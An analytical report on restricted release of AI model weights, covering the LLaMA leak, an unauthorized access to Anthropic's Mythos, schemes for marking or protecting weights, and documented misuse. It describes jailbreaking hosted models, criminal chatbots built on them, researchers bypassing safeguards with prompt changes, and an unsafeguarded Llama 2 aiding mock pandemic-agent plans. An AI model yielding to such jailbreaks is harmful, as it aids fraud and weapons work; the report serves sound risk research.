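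Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The article also cites Bloomberg's finding that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

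Anthropic's restriction failed within a day, sooner than Meta's did. But the group gained access to a model, not a copy of it, and nobody reported that any weights had been taken. Anthropic could end that access by closing the route through the vendor. Without the weights, the group couldn't share the model on a torrent or alter it to strip out safeguards.

Hosted access does not undo what people have already done with a model, so someone who had spent those days looking for flaws in widely used software would keep whatever they found. The leak formula also applies, because each contractor and vendor login is another possible point of failure. The main advantage of hosted access is that a single failure does much less damage.

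| | LLaMA | OPT-175B | Miqu | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer gave outsiders | Weights | Weights | Weights | Use of a hosted model |
| Who received it | Approved researchers, number unpublished | 668 entities by July 2022 | A few selected customers | A limited number of companies |
| What got out | All four models | A converted copy | A compressed copy | Use of the model by a small group |
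| When | Six days after the announcement | By autumn 2023, up to 17 months after it | Early 2024 | The day of the announcement |
| Could the developer cut off access afterwards? | No | No | No | Yes |

These cases are not a fair sample, because no newspaper reports it when a company gives its weights to three partners under contract and nothing goes wrong. The table therefore shows that restricted releases can fail under different arrangements, but not how often they fail.

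### Marking each copy

Film studios put a distinct watermark on each "screener", the early copy of a film that they send to a critic, so that they can trace a pirated version to its source. The Center for AI Safety proposed fixes based on doing something similar with AI models.

A simple way to mark a model would be to change some of its weights very slightly, in a different pattern for each recipient. But rounding destroys such small differences when users compress the model to 4 bits per weight, as people did with LLaMA within days of the leak.

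The Center's other idea was to give each copy a hidden Trojan, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. A developer could train each recipient's copy to answer the same nonsense phrase with a different word. After a leak, the developer would type in the phrase and identify the leaked copy by its answer. The mark can survive compression because it is part of how the model behaves, but the developer has to train every copy separately.

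Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) briefly reviewed research on both sorts of mark in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*. They concluded that existing methods hold up well under ordinary fine-tuning but offer no strong guarantee against someone trying to remove the mark. Two recipients could also compare their copies for differences.

Even a perfect mark can only discourage leakers by threatening to expose them, which lowers *p* but does not change *n*. In the example with 3,000 recipients, halving *p* reduces the chance of a leak from 95% to 78%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require deterring all but about one in 58 of the people who would otherwise have leaked. The personal download link in the LLaMA torrent was an accidental mark, but it did not deter the leaker, perhaps because the leaker had not noticed it. Marks are also useless against a thief who takes the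 files from an honest recipient, because they identify the recipient instead of the thief.

### Encryption and supervised access

The Center also suggested encrypting the weights. Encryption protects a file while it is being sent or stored, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A researcher with an encrypted copy of LLaMA and the key could have decrypted the files and posted them.

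Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. It is far too slow for this purpose, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that it did not yet work for large networks. Yang and colleagues also say that cryptographic methods increase delay by orders of magnitude.

Confidential computing is more practical. A protected part of the hardware holds the key and runs only approved code, which decrypts the weights, uses them to answer a request and releases only the answer. Nevo found security experts surprisingly united in their enthusiasm for the idea, but warned against treating it as a complete solution. At the time, Nvidia's H100 was the only graphics processor that supported it, and the design did not attempt to resist physical attacks. That is a serious gap in a restricted release, because the recipient owns the machine and can tamper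 with it in private for as long as they like. Requiring such expensive hardware would also have defeated much of the purpose of LLaMA, which Meta had designed for researchers without large budgets.

Nevo had other suggestions for people who need to work with the weights themselves. They were meant for a company's own employees, but a developer could offer the same arrangements to visiting researchers:

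- A researcher can run programs that the company's security staff have checked in advance.
- A researcher can run any program at all on a secure server, but the server sends back very little output, perhaps 100 bits per second.
- A researcher who needs completely free access can work in a secured room and leave without the data.

Nevo pointed out that people can't take in information much faster than 100 bits per second, so a limit at that rate is less restrictive than it sounds. A researcher who wants a chart can download the plotted numbers and draw it on their own computer. Copying the weights, however, becomes impractical. The largest LLaMA is about a trillion bits, which would take around 330 years to extract at that speed. Even the smallest, compressed to 4 bits per weight, would take eight and a half years.

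This kind of supervised access could have supported much of the research into bias and toxicity that Meta gave as its reason for sharing LLaMA. But Meta would have had to build and staff the system and pay for everyone's computing, whereas emailing a link cost very little. Researchers would also have lost the freedom to work on their own machines without Meta's permission.

### Releasing altered weights

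Some researchers have tried to make model files that people can run on their own machines but that are less useful to a leaker than the original weights. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented attempt, TaylorMLP, which is designed to let a developer release a working model without revealing all of its weights.

TaylorMLP uses a standard piece of calculus, the Taylor series. Near a chosen point *z*₀, a smooth curve is approximately a sum of powers:

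*y* ≈ Θ₀ + Θ₁(*z* − *z*₀) + Θ₂(*z* − *z*₀)² + …

Parts of a language model multiply numbers by weights, pass the results through a fixed curve and then multiply them by more weights. Wang and colleagues replaced the curve with its Taylor series, an approximation that gets closer as terms are added. They mixed some of the model's weights into the series' coefficients, the Θs. The developer publishes the coefficients and keeps those weights secret.

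The extra terms also slow the model down. The designers intended this, because a slow model is less attractive for large-scale unauthorised use. A developer would give the original weights only to approved users. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3-8B, using terms up to the fourth power, the model still averaged 44% across four tests but took 4.3 times as long to produce each token.

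Wang and colleagues claimed that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the hidden weights. They tested whether an attacker could relearn them by training the model on new examples. With another model, Mistral-7B, the attacker's version averaged 7.8%, compared with 46.1% for the original.

A year later Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker can calculate the hidden weights directly instead of relearning them. Each hidden weight contributes to several of the published coefficients, which give enough information to recover it. In tests on six models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, they recovered more than 99.7% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. The slowest run took under ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor, and they estimated its cost at 22 cents.

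Yang and colleagues concluded more broadly that designers of such schemes should state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, prove from recognised mathematical assumptions that the scheme prevents it, and then have people try to break the scheme. This matters more for weights than for most software, because a developer who discovers a flaw in the scheme can't recall the models already released with it.

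TaylorMLP would not have stopped the LLaMA torrent even if it had been secure. Someone could have posted the altered files, and everyone who downloaded them would have had a slower but working LLaMA.

A more recent proposal is to release the weights but withhold certain abilities. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained what they call tiered language models. Anyone can download the weights and use them as an ordinary model. Authorised users also get a secret key that specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the weights, which gives the model additional abilities.

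The developer has to build this in from the start, because shuffling the weights of a finished model ruins it. El Feghali and colleagues therefore trained both arrangements together on public text, then trained the secret one on private material while penalising changes to the public model's behaviour. The additional training for the secret arrangement can take as little as 5% of the usual computing.

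In one test they taught a model 400 invented biographies. It recalled every fact with the key and none without it. They then played an attacker by fine-tuning the public model on half of the biographies, which revealed nothing about the other half. Recall also stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key.

These are good results on very small models. The larger of the two had 650 million parameters, a tenth as many as the smallest LLaMA, and the hidden abilities were harmless stand-ins such as knowing Spanish. El Feghali and colleagues had no mathematical proof of security and tried only three kinds of attack. They also found that the private training left traces that partly revealed which weights the key moves. After what happened to TaylorMLP, it would be unwise to rely on the method before other researchers have tried hard to break it.

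A tiered model would also leave its developer with a version of Meta's problem, because an authorised user could publish the key. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 266 kilobytes, small enough to attach to an email. The formula for *n* holders then applies to the people with keys. The benefit would be a smaller *n*, since researchers who don't need the dangerous abilities could use the public model without a key.

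### How much of the lesson holds up

Ladish's version is well supported. When many people hold ordinary copies of a model that the public badly wants, somebody will probably publish one. The argument doesn't depend on researchers being especially untrustworthy, and it would have been sound even if LLaMA had stayed private. OPT-175B qualifies it, because sharing a model with hundreds of people is less risky when hardly anyone else wants it or can run it.

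The Center for AI Safety's claim also remains largely true of weights on other people's machines. The schemes published since 2023 have either been broken or not been proven at a useful scale, and identifying marks only help to find the leaker after a leak. Developers have reasonable ways to let outsiders study a model without giving them a copy, but these cost more and give researchers less freedom.

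The Decoder's conclusion that responsible deployment has failed goes well beyond the evidence. Meta used one of the weakest methods available for keeping a model private. The Mythos incident was embarrassing, but it left Anthropic with the only known copies of the model.

A developer who gives weights to many outsiders would do best to treat this as publishing them on an unknown date. The delay before the weights become public can still be worthwhile if people use it to prepare, but the developer can't choose how long it lasts. It was probably most of a year or longer for OPT-175B and six days for LLaMA.

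## What people did with the leaked weights

After the leak in March 2023, anyone could run LLaMA without supervision, which made it possible to test predictions about misuse. Some experts expected a wave of fraud and others very little. Most of the LLaMA misuse that journalists and researchers later described was hate speech and sexual role-play, written for people who had asked for it. Criminals began selling chatbots to one another that year, but nearly all the ones that researchers could trace ran on hosted models from companies such as OpenAI.

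### The forecasts of March 2023

Jeffrey Ladish, who thought the leak was predictable, warned people in a tweet to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing". Phishing messages trick people into handing over passwords or money. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduced the tweet.

Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, expected spam, romance scams, fake news and automated radicalisation. He thought running models at home would remove the thin layer of defence that companies like OpenAI provided.

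Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor took a calmer view on their blog, AI as Normal Technology, about ten days after Meta's announcement. *The LLaMA is out of the bag* points out that slightly weaker models, such as GPT-J, had been free to download for years. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented malicious use of them apart from a research study. Reporters had found plenty of other misuse of language models, including students cheating, bots flooding a science fiction magazine with stories, and a university sending an AI-written condolence message after a shooting, so they should have found malicious uses too if there had been any.

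Narayanan and Kapoor thought the explanation was that writing text had never been the hard part of spreading lies or running scams. Lies are already easy to produce, and a spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the scam.

Narayanan and Kapoor first supported this with a paper by Cormac Herley, who had proposed that Nigerian scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a program that writes better emails would not help them. But Jenna Burrell, drawing on years of fieldwork, objected that the scammers' stories had become more plausible over time, contrary to Herley's theory. Narayanan and Kapoor added a note accepting her objection as a good reason not to rely on Herley. This weakens their case a little, since scammers trying to sound plausible have a use for a fluent writing tool.

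Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with Ladish less than it seemed. Ladish had predicted personalised messages, and they thought the biggest threat from language models was probably the ability to hold a personal conversation, rather than the ability to produce text cheaply.

They proposed that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still "conspicuously absent in the next few months". They counted a use as malicious only if someone meant to harm the recipient, so a website that publishes bad AI articles to save money would not qualify. In an update, they named two things that would count against publishing models openly: criminals using AI-written malware in real attacks, and open models enabling more such attacks than ChatGPT already did.

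### What people built within weeks

In an article published on 8 March, Stella Biderman told The Verge that the computing power LLaMA needed would be the "number one constraint" on its use, because most people could not run the largest version. Two days later Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, the program Willison used in his laptop experiment. Gerganov wrote in the original instructions, which Willison later quoted, that the program "was hacked in an evening" and that he had no idea whether it worked correctly.

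Willison got the 7B model working and soon moved up to the 13B. He had expected to wait a few more years to run a GPT-3-class model at home, because GPT-3 itself would have needed several graphics processors costing at least $8,000 each.

On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token. The next day Anish Thite ran LLaMA on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. At those speeds, a 100-token paragraph would take about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 minutes on the phone. Both were too slow for practical use, but they showed how little hardware the model needed.

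LLaMA was still awkward to use. It was a base model, so it might respond to a question with another question, as if writing out an exam paper. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models largely fixed this with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that follows instructions. The center announced Alpaca on 13 March, less than three weeks after Meta announced LLaMA (Stanford CRFM, *Alpaca*, 2023).

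The Stanford researchers used a shortcut called self-instruct, in which an existing model writes the training examples. They had OpenAI's hosted model text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned LLaMA on them. The project cost less than $600. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA came out, and that somebody was bound to do this first (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023).

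Stanford put a demonstration of Alpaca online but withdrew it on 21 March because of its cost and its weak content filters. The researchers also banned commercial use. Willison quotes their reasons in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*: LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to build competing models, and the researchers had not designed adequate safety measures.

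Stanford's researchers asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Stanford eventually published them as a "diff", a file that records how each Alpaca weight differs from the corresponding LLaMA weight. The diff is useless on its own, but anyone who has LLaMA's weights can add the two together to get Alpaca. This let Stanford avoid distributing Meta's model, but it kept few people from getting Alpaca after the leak, because LLaMA's weights were available by torrent.

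Alpaca probably did not depend on the leak. Stanford's researchers were the kind of academics Meta had invited to apply, and they were openly consulting the company about their next step. Gerganov's program contained no weights, so approved researchers could use it too. The leak mattered more to the hobbyists who took up both projects, most of whom had little chance of getting Meta's approval. In June 2023 a Meta spokeswoman said that GPT-4 x Alpaca, a derivative that YouTube tutorials recommended for building "uncensored" chatbots, had been obtained and published outside Meta's approval process.

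### The case that the leak did good

Matthew Di Ferrante, the engineer who had checked the leaked files, told The Verge that open systems were a net good because they kept OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only suppliers of advanced models. Willison also thought the technology was too important for a small group of companies to control. He compared the moment to the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that outside developers then quickly improved. He thought one of their additions had put it ahead of a leading commercial rival.

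Shawn Presser, who had mirrored the files, hoped that people would train private assistants on their own emails and ask those assistants about past ideas or the week's schedule. A hosted model could do the same, but the user would have to send the emails to someone else's server.

The leak also let more people do research that needs the weights. One example, from the comments under Narayanan and Kapoor's article, is testing whether a language model forms an internal model of the world. Academics could already ask Meta for the weights, so the leak mainly helped people whom Meta had turned down or who had no institutional affiliation. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness does more good than harm and cites earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B.

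That article also points out that a leak, unlike open publication, gives the greatest advantage to people who don't mind breaking the rules. Bad actors will use the leaked files, while conscientious researchers will respect Meta's copyright and hold back, as Stanford did with Alpaca's weights.

Most of this is testimony from enthusiasts, and nobody seems to have measured how much research or competition the leak added. The best evidence of a lasting benefit is llama.cpp, which grew into a standard tool for running many companies' models on ordinary computers. The team behind it joined Hugging Face in February 2026. But Gerganov might have written something similar for the next good open model, and Meta released Llama 2 openly only a few months after the leak, in July 2023. The leak probably brought many of these benefits forward rather than creating them.

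The leak might also have made developers less willing to share their models. Presser was pleased with the leak but told VICE, for *People Used Facebook's Leaked AI to Create a 'Based' Chatbot*, that it would lead to fewer model releases in the long term. Meta, at least, became more open within months.

### Hate speech and dating

People soon used LLaMA in ways Meta had not wanted. Some of the reported cases depended on the leaked files much more than others.

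| Reported use | Scale | Model | Did it depend on the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasedGPT, a chatbot prompted into hate speech (March 2023) | One bot, over 350 members | Original LLaMA | Disputed |
| Writing messages for Tinder (March 2023) | One online channel | Original LLaMA | Disputed |
| Extremist chatbots on 4chan (spring 2023) | Screenshots, no count | Original LLaMA and a hosted service | Probably, for those using LLaMA |
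| Sexual role-play sites (2023) | Eight founders who had used Meta's models | Leaked LLaMA, Llama 2 and hosted models | Some did at first |
| Criminal chatbots (2023) | 212 found, models identified for 205 | 202 hosted, 3 from the Llama family | Two at most |

Alfredo Ortega, a security software engineer, built BasedGPT, which connected LLaMA to the chat service Discord so that other people could try it. Users got it to rank ethnic groups from worst to best and to defend a racial slur. This took little effort because LLaMA was a base model, so when a user typed the title of a racist list, it continued the text with the list itself.

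BasedGPT performed poorly at other tasks. When VICE asked who won the Second World War, the bot began its answer with "40,579,371". Ortega said that it could not hold a conversation and needed carefully worded prompts, but found it more creative than ChatGPT. Most of the people who saw the hateful output were members of the Discord server, and some had joined because they wanted an uncensored model.

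It's unclear whether Ortega used the leak. VICE said the bot was built from the leaked model, but *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Ortega said the copy was a legitimate download. If Ortega was right, the best-known early misuse of LLaMA could have happened without a leak.

Ortega's server also had a channel for using the bot on Tinder. VICE's *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches* reports that a user copied a match's messages into Discord, got a suggested reply and pasted it back by hand, though people later described this as automated dating. The bot wrote lines such as "Hey, I like your dog" but had trouble being flirty. VICE found no clear sign that anyone had got a date this way. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before, wrote better profiles than the bot did.

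Extremists' use of the model was more worrying. Siegel's *‘RedPilled AI’* (2023) described how 4chan users shared LLaMA setup guides and posted screenshots of altered versions that repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Some users had made characters that mocked Black people and left-wing activists, and others generated violent sexual stories. 4chan users had worked out how to alter the model within two weeks of the leak. Siegel also mentioned an uncensored LLaMA derivative that could give advice on joining the Islamic State.

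Siegel feared that such bots would radicalise people, but the evidence is screenshots, which show what a model wrote but not whether it influenced anyone. The characters came from LLaMA and from Character.AI, a hosted service. Siegel also expected the bots to improve with use, but a downloaded model doesn't learn from its conversations unless somebody retrains it.

By June 2023 American politicians were also citing LLaMA as a danger. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, from Senator Hawley's office, says that people had already misused ChatGPT, a hosted model, for malware, phishing and financial fraud. For LLaMA it gives the results of test prompts instead. LLaMA complied with a request for a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needs money, while ChatGPT refused. The comparison shows that LLaMA would help a fraudster, but the examples of actual fraud involved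 ChatGPT.

### Sexual role-play

Sexual chatbots were the largest documented use of LLaMA that Meta would have objected to. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578*, dated 26 June 2023, records allegations that people were using the model for chatbots that acted out violent and illegal sexual fantasies. The record relies on a Washington Post story, which Harrison Dupré also summarised in *People Are Using Meta's New AI to Make Graphic Sexbots*.

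Weiss and Sternlicht interviewed 18 developers and founders for *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (2024). Eight founders said they used or had used Meta's models. Several sites allowed text-only sexual role-play with child characters, and one, Chub AI, offered more than 500 such scenarios. Experts disagreed about whether the chats would encourage real abuse or replace images of it, and the legal scholars Weiss and Sternlicht consulted doubted that the text was illegal.

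Some of the chatbot business grew out of the leak. Jerry Meng, who created the companion app Kindroid, said the leak had been "pivotal in getting it in the hands of tinkerers". The creator of another chatbot, Allie, called the improvement from earlier open models to LLaMA "huge". This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which treated GPT-J as only slightly less capable than LLaMA. The difference evidently mattered to a business that needs a model to stay in character.

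Uncensored chatbots began with OpenAI's hosted models. Users tricked these into ignoring their rules, and had to find new tricks whenever OpenAI blocked the old ones. The founder of Janitor AI still considered GPT-4 the best companion if prompted correctly. Chub, the most extreme site that Weiss and Sternlicht found, launched its own chat service in July 2023 using Llama 2, which Meta had just released for commercial use. Chub's founder said this openness had set off a gold rush, and the site was soon earning over $1 million a year. Weiss and Sternlicht don't say how many of the eight founders had used the leaked version, so the leak's share of the business is unknown.

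### Criminal chatbots

The best measurements from the period are in *Malla*, by Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024). They looked for malicious LLM applications ("Mallas"), which they defined as chatbots that produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums and found 14 services for sale. They also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can set up a chatbot on top of an existing model.

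Lin and colleagues then worked out which models these chatbots used. Poe and FlowGPT name the model on each project's page. The researchers also obtained nine of the services and read their code or watched their network traffic. They identified the model behind seven services, and in three cases confirmed the result by training a classifier to recognise each model's style.

| Model | Type | Free projects | Services for sale |
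|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Hosted by OpenAI | 174 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | Hosted by OpenAI | 6 | 0 |
| Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 | Hosted by OpenAI | 0 | 3 |
| Two versions of Claude | Hosted by Anthropic | 16 | 0 |
| Pygmalion-13B | Downloadable, Llama family | 2 | 0 |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Downloadable, from Llama 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 198 | 7 |

Of these 205 chatbots, 202 used hosted models. FreedomGPT, the one service that used a Llama model, used a derivative of Llama 2 rather than the leaked LLaMA. It is unclear whether the two Pygmalion projects used the leaked weights. Lin and colleagues describe Pygmalion-13B as a refined version of the original LLaMA-13B, but the download page they cite is for Pygmalion-2, a successor built on Llama 2. At most two of the criminal chatbots in the study, and possibly none, therefore came from the leaked weights.

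These figures overstate how much criminals prefer hosted models. Nearly all of the sample came from Poe and FlowGPT, which exist to give people access to hosted models, and a criminal who ran LLaMA privately would not appear there. The seven services are better evidence, but there are few of them, and they do not include WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot, which took in $28,325 in under two months. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT but never received access.

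A criminal in 2023 still had good reasons to choose a hosted model. They needed no hardware of their own to use one, and people freely shared jailbreak prompts online, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Hosted models also tended to write better code. FreedomGPT seldom refused and supplied code in 90% of tests, but only 21% of its answers contained code that would compile, meaning a computer could turn it into a program. DarkGPT, which used OpenAI's Davinci-003, supplied code every time, and 65% of it compiled. Safeguards did limit some hosted services. XXXGPT, a jailbroken GPT-3.5, produced code in only 14% of tests, and 5% of its answers compiled.

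Hosting also let companies shut services down. When OpenAI retired its Davinci models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working, though that was not why OpenAI retired them. FreedomGPT was still running in March, and neither OpenAI nor Meta could have switched it off. Companies don't always use this power, though. Lin and colleagues reported the malicious projects to Poe and FlowGPT in late 2023, but 150 of the 198 were still available the following March.

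The study also offers some evidence on Ladish's prediction. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people a mixture of genuine emails, phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, and phishing emails written by criminal chatbots. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older phishing emails. The chatbots' emails tended to demand urgent action on an account, which made people suspicious. However, these were generic messages generated from advertised prompts, so the result is only weak evidence about the personalised phishing that Ladish had in mind.

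Lin and colleagues also looked for evidence that the chatbots had been used in real attacks. They compared the phishing emails and websites they had generated with 71 reported emails and 36,343 reported web pages, and found none similar enough to suggest a common source. They also found no earlier reports of the malicious code. This was a weak test because a language model rarely produces the same text twice, so a criminal could have used the same chatbot without leaving anything that matched the researchers' samples.

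The study covered ordinary cybercrime but not influence operations, in which governments or political groups secretly try to sway opinion. Sellers advertised three of the 14 services as able to write misinformation but offered no examples.

### How much silence proves

Meta has no record of what people do with LLaMA on their own computers, and an email doesn't show which model wrote it. OpenAI can search its records for fraudsters, so there would probably be more reports about ChatGPT than about LLaMA even if criminals used both equally.

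Matt Salganik, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapoor, suggested to them in March 2023 that malicious users might be harder to spot than students who cheat. He compared this to wildlife biology, where researchers adjust their counts because some species are harder to spot. One of the pair replied in the comments that this was possible in theory but implausible. Programs that detect AI-written text often misjudge individual messages, but they work much better on large collections. Someone who tried to evade them might find it easier to write the text by hand.

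The point about large collections is sound. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If people wrote all 10,000 scam emails in a batch, it would flag about 500. If AI wrote 1,000 of them, it would flag 800 of those and 450 of the other 9,000, for a total of 1,250. Nobody could trust an individual flag, but the increase would be obvious.

However, the method needs an accurate error rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 7% of human scam emails instead of 5%, it would flag 700 in a batch of 10,000 written entirely by people, and an analyst who assumed 5% would conclude that AI had written about 270 of the 10,000. The method also requires access to the messages. Email companies hold vast amounts of spam, but few outsiders can examine private chats in which a scammer courts one victim for weeks, the kind of conversation that worried Narayanan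 and Kapoor most. Even a perfect detector of AI text might not show whether the text came from LLaMA or ChatGPT.

The lack of reported misuse is stronger evidence that little occurred if misuse was likely to come to light. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals are using LLaMA on a large scale. If such use had a 90% chance of producing a public report within four months, the absence of one should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the chance of a report were only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. Crude mass spam is probably closer to the first case, and a few careful fraudsters are closer to the second. The lack of reports is therefore quite strong evidence against misuse on the enormous scale that some people feared in March 2023, but only weak evidence against modest or well-hidden misuse.

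Some of the harm done with image generators is much easier to see than the harm expected from LLaMA. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Investigators can find and study these images, and their existence is itself the harm. LLaMA only wrote text, and much of the harm that people expected from it would have happened later, when somebody believed a lie or sent money to a scammer.

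Narayanan and Kapoor defined malicious text as text meant to harm its recipient, and by that definition the evidence mostly supported their view. BasedGPT, the 4chan bots and the sexual chatbots that journalists had reported by June 2023 produced text for people who had asked for it. But the definition is rather narrow. Someone who builds a bot to make fellow extremists more hateful may intend serious harm to other people, even though the bot's users enjoy it.

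LLaMA's weakness also limits what the test can show. Its smaller versions struggled to hold a conversation without further training, and better hosted models were easy to access. If fraudsters ignored LLaMA because ChatGPT did the job better, they might still use a leaked model that was better than anything else they could get.

Criminals also had little time to build anything. The first underground service Lin and colleagues found went on sale on 12 April 2023, and listings grew from two to 12 in July and August. By then Meta had released Llama 2, which was more capable than LLaMA and legal to download, so anyone who wanted an unsupervised model had little reason to look for the leaked weights. Narayanan and Kapoor's test of the leak had lasted about four and a half months, and most of the criminal services appeared as it was ending.

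## What controlled tests say about the harm that available weights add

The FBI received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and about 300,000 in 2023, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). These totals can't show whether LLaMA's leak in 2023 contributed to the increase, because ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the torrent appeared, and reports might have risen without any of these models.

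Even a complete record of what criminals did with LLaMA would not show what they would have done without it. Someone who wrote a scam email with LLaMA might otherwise have used ChatGPT or written it by hand. Researchers can estimate the difference the model makes by giving similar people the same task and letting only some of them use it. If they assign people at random and the groups are large enough, any difference in the results is probably due to the model. But the participants are volunteers rather than criminals, and the experiment measures only what people can do, not what they will choose to do.

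### Marginal risk in six steps

The harm that a model's availability adds to what people could already do without it is called its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
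3. Find out how well existing defences, such as spam filters and laws, deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The fourth step depends on what the model is compared with, which might be a web search, older software or a hosted model. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that hosted models are safe.

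They then examined seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only one, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, fully covered all six steps. The other six could not show on their own that open-weight models increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

In their own preliminary assessments, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image generators to depict a particular person and there was no good way to stop them.

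Some of the 25 people who wrote the paper had an interest in open release, including Joelle Pineau, who had defended Meta's handling of LLaMA. But the method doesn't favour either side, and Jeffrey Ladish, a critic of releasing powerful models' weights, agreed that people assessing misuse should make this comparison.

### Phishing with LLaMA

Phishing is a good test of the method because researchers have measured how often people click on different kinds of email. The threat is a fraudster with a laptop and little writing skill who uses LLaMA to personalise emails that lure people into clicking a link.

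Skilled people could already write very effective phishing emails. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, Heiding and Park (2024) sent emails to 112 volunteers. Generic phishing emails got clicks from 19–28% of recipients, emails written by GPT-4 from 30–44%, and emails that people designed using a set of psychological rules from 69–79%.

Existing defences work best against mass mailings. When Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested ordinary spam for a later experiment, many email programs blocked it, often because someone had already reported its text or links. The researchers had to make it less suspicious to get it through. A personalised email with new wording and a new link would avoid that particular check, whether a person or a model wrote it.

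The table shows what LLaMA would have added for a fraudster with 1,000 targets if it wrote phishing emails as well as GPT-4, an assumption that overstates LLaMA's ability. The figures are estimates based on the midpoints of Heiding and Park's ranges.

| What the fraudster would do without LLaMA | Clicks without LLaMA | Clicks with LLaMA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send generic emails | 235 | 370 | +135 |
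| Use GPT-4 for every email | 370 | 370 | 0 |
| Use GPT-4 until OpenAI closes the account after 200 emails, then send generic ones | 262 | 370 | +108 |
| Write every email with expert skill | 740 | 370 | −370 |

A skilled fraudster might still use LLaMA to save time, despite getting fewer clicks. For most other fraudsters, the GPT-4 row is probably the most realistic, because hosted models were easy to misuse. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues got around the safeguards of the models they used by making simple changes to their prompts. So LLaMA added little for anyone who could use a hosted model freely. It would have added more if hosting companies had caught fraudsters quickly.

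New defences might reduce even that added harm. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hosted model from Anthropic, to screen 381 emails for phishing. It flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails in the test, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would be far too high for an ordinary inbox.

The main uncertainty is how clicks in an experiment relate to money lost in real fraud. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they may have been unusually willing to click. Fraudsters may also be limited by something other than writing, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued after the leak. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives their argument some support, reporting that 3,937 targeted phishing emails from an industry database scored only 8.6%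 for personalisation, well below emails that researchers generated with language models. Either criminals were making little use of language models' ability to personalise emails, or people mostly report the cruder emails and miss the personalised ones.

### The Llama 2 hackathon

Many people worry more about biological weapons than about phishing because one successful attack could kill a great many people. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied this risk in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They held a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for 17 people, from complete beginners in biology to graduate students.

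The participants pretended to be terrorists looking for a way to obtain a virus from a past pandemic, and were told to be open about their aims. The organisers chose a virus to which most people now have some immunity, so that the exercise would carry little risk. Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one without. They had one to three hours and could also search the web.

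The version with safeguards refused nearly all openly malicious requests, while the altered model nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained a complete plan, although one came very close. All but one participant found the altered model much more helpful, but its invented facts and citations also wasted their time.

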